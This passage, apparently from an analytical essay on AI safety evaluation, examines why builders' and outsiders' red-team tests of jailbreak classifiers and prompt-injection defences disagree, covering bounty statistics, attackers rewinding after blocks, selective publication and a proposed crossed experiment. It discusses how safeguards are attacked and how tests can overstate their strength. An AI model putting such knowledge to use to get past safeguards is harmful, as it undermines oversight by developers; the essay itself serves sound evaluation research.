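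Outsiders could have been misled in the same way. The builders of another model reported that it still classified 31.4 per cent of images correctly under attack. Used alone, one of AutoAttack's four attacks left 89 per cent correctly classified, while another left none. If Croce and Hein had used only the weaker of these two attacks, they would have found the defence much stronger than its builders had.

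The sample is incomplete because several teams did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code. If teams with weak defences were less likely to cooperate, the typical drop across all teams would be larger than 4 points.

### Outsiders can make a safeguard look stronger

Anthropic's internal attacker completed some tasks on Fable 5, while the private bounty produced no successes. The attacker's tasks were short, which probably helped. Anthropic says the attacker could also rewind after a block, which bounty participants could not do.

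Rewinding alone could greatly increase an attacker's success rate. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the safeguard blocks each step half the time. An attacker who must start again after every block completes the task with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent per attempt. If the attacker can instead try each step up to five times, and the tries are independent, the probability is (1 − 0.5^5)^10, or about 73 per cent. Even with the same ideas, the first attacker would have about a 14 per cent chance of failing 2,000 times in a row.

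A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by hiring independent testers and giving them only a chat window. The four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra had more access than that, but less than OpenAI's internal attackers, so their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is weak evidence that none existed.

### What zero successes prove

A test with no successes still puts a limit on the success rate. If each of *n* attempts has the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

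(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For the 2,000 submissions in the private Fable 5 bounty, the bound is about 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent per submission. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 submissions would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so the result is little reassurance against someone who can try as often as the testers did.

One person's submissions are also not independent, because people reuse their ideas. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of submissions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of submissions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of one person's submissions. Anthropic does not say how many people entered the private bounty. If 20 people made 100 submissions each and *ρ* was 0.1, the 2,000 submissions would be equivalent to about 183 independent ones, and the bound would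 rise to 1.6 per cent. If each person's submissions always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 14 per cent. When every submission fails, the analyst cannot estimate *ρ* from the data and has to assume a value.

Even the corrected bound applies only to attempts like those the participants made. A new author may try things that none of them considered, just as the question-answering models did worse on questions from writers they had not seen in training. Suppose one attacker in ten knows a technique that works. In a group of 20, there is a 12 per cent chance that nobody knows it, however many attempts each member makes. If 40 people make 50 submissions each, the total is still 2,000, but that chance falls to 1.5 per cent. Adding authors can therefore help more than getting extra attempts from the same ones.

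Counting people instead of hours can also change the conclusion. Four people answered every question in Anthropic's public challenge, when nobody had in its earlier bounty. Luck seemed an unlikely reason for this when we counted hours, but it is harder to dismiss when we count people. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 public entrants passed the first question and four of them passed all eight. If each of the bounty's 183 active participants had had the same 4-in-339 chance of answering every question, there would still have been an 11 per cent chance that nobody did.

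A success rate of zero is also uninformative if the attack would have failed without the safeguard. Narisetty and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on Progent in AgentDojo's simulated office, but none succeeded there without Progent either. In a typical case, their small model read the injected instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding the office results raises the average success rate from 2.6 to about 4 per cent for their adaptive attack, and from 4.2 to about 6 per cent for the standard attack.

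### Which results get published

The pairs in the table are not a random sample, because both builders and outsiders choose what to publish. Developers often leave out or play down what outsiders found. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of Anthropic's classifiers. But their table comparing four versions leaves out the universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty, and the paper mentions these only in a footnote. Anthropic's 2025 announcement also thanks three outside groups for attacking other prototypes but doesn't give their results. Readers can't tell whether the missing results are good or bad.

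Outside researchers have the opposite incentive. A successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one, which may only mean that the attacker made a mistake. Suppose outsiders attack 100 defences and find a 60-point gap in 30 of them and no gap in the other 70. The true average gap is 18 points. If they publish all 30 successes but only one in ten of the failures, the average published gap will be 49 points.

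Reporting only the best of several attacks adds a smaller bias. If a team tries 20 attacks on 40 tasks each, and every attack really works half the time, the best will typically appear to work about 65 per cent of the time. CAISI reported only the strongest of its new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this bias is much too small to explain a 70-point gap.

Selective publication tends to make the gap look smaller when developers do it and larger when outsiders do. Nobody has measured either effect for AI safeguards, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out. Testers could avoid both by registering each test in advance and agreeing to publish the result whatever it is.

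### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure authorship, researchers would need to vary it separately from skill. The simplest way is for two teams that have each built a safeguard to attack both safeguards. The attack success rates might look like this:

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Team A attacks | 10% | 20% |
| Team B attacks | 40% | 30% |

Looking only at safeguard A, its builders succeed on 10 per cent of tasks and the outsiders on 40 per cent, so inflation is 30 points. For safeguard B it is minus 10. Neither figure is the effect of authorship, because team B is simply better at attacking. Averaging the two cancels out the difference in skill:

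authorship effect = [(20 + 40) − (10 + 30)] ÷ 2 = 10 points

In this example, each team does 10 points worse against its own safeguard than we would expect from its skill. This assumes that the effects of the team's skill and the safeguard's difficulty simply add up. Checking that assumption would require more teams and safeguards.

The organisers could then vary effort and access within each team by dividing its attackers at random into four groups. Two groups would get 20 hours and two would get 200. Within each pair, one group would see only the finished product, while the other would also get the design documents and the filter's reasons for each block. Every group would attack both safeguards, with half the attackers starting on their own team's. If the authorship effect disappeared in the groups with 200 hours, builders would mainly need more time. If it disappeared in the groups with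 the design documents, access would explain most of it.

The other causes of the gap need to stay fixed. Neither safeguard would change during the test, and everyone could adapt their attacks. Judges would apply one definition of success without knowing who wrote each attack. Each team could write half of the tasks, which would also show whether a safeguard does better on tasks its own builders chose.

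The experiment also needs far fewer teams if each one attacks both its own safeguard and another team's. Suppose teams' success rates typically vary by 20 points. Comparing builders with a separate group of outsiders would then take about 63 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. If each team attacks both safeguards, and the gap between its two results typically varies by only 10 points after allowing for difficulty, about ten teams would be enough.

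Commercial developers may refuse to show rivals how their filters work, so academic groups with open-source defences would be better placed to start. Even in their experiments, the measured effect of authorship would include the benefit of what builders know about their design but haven't documented.

None of the tests in the table comes close to the full design, but several include parts of it. *AutoDojo* ran one attack program on ten defences, including PIGuard and ROPE, which some of its researchers had helped to build. This fills one row of the crossed table. An unconnected team would need to attack the same defences under the same conditions to fill another. Gray Swan's second competition, which CAISI helped to analyse, tested attacks across many models but did not compare entrants with the models' builders.

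Narisetty and colleagues came closer to changing only who wrote the attacks, since they followed the Progent developers' approach and repeated the study three times. But they also replaced the developers' GPT-4o with a much smaller model and did not run the developers' adaptive attacks on it. Running those attacks on the smaller model would directly compare developers' and outsiders' attacks on the same system.

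Anthropic may already have the data for a related test of how shared attack data affects results. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on red teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, the best version missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks. They give no matching figure for new attacks by red teamers whose earlier work had been used in training. If both sets of attacks were of the same kind and difficulty, the difference between the two figures would show how much the classifiers benefit from having learned an attacker's habits. The researchers would also need to hold back some exchanges for the final measurement, because they used this test set to choose how much weight to give the probe when combining it with other classifiers.
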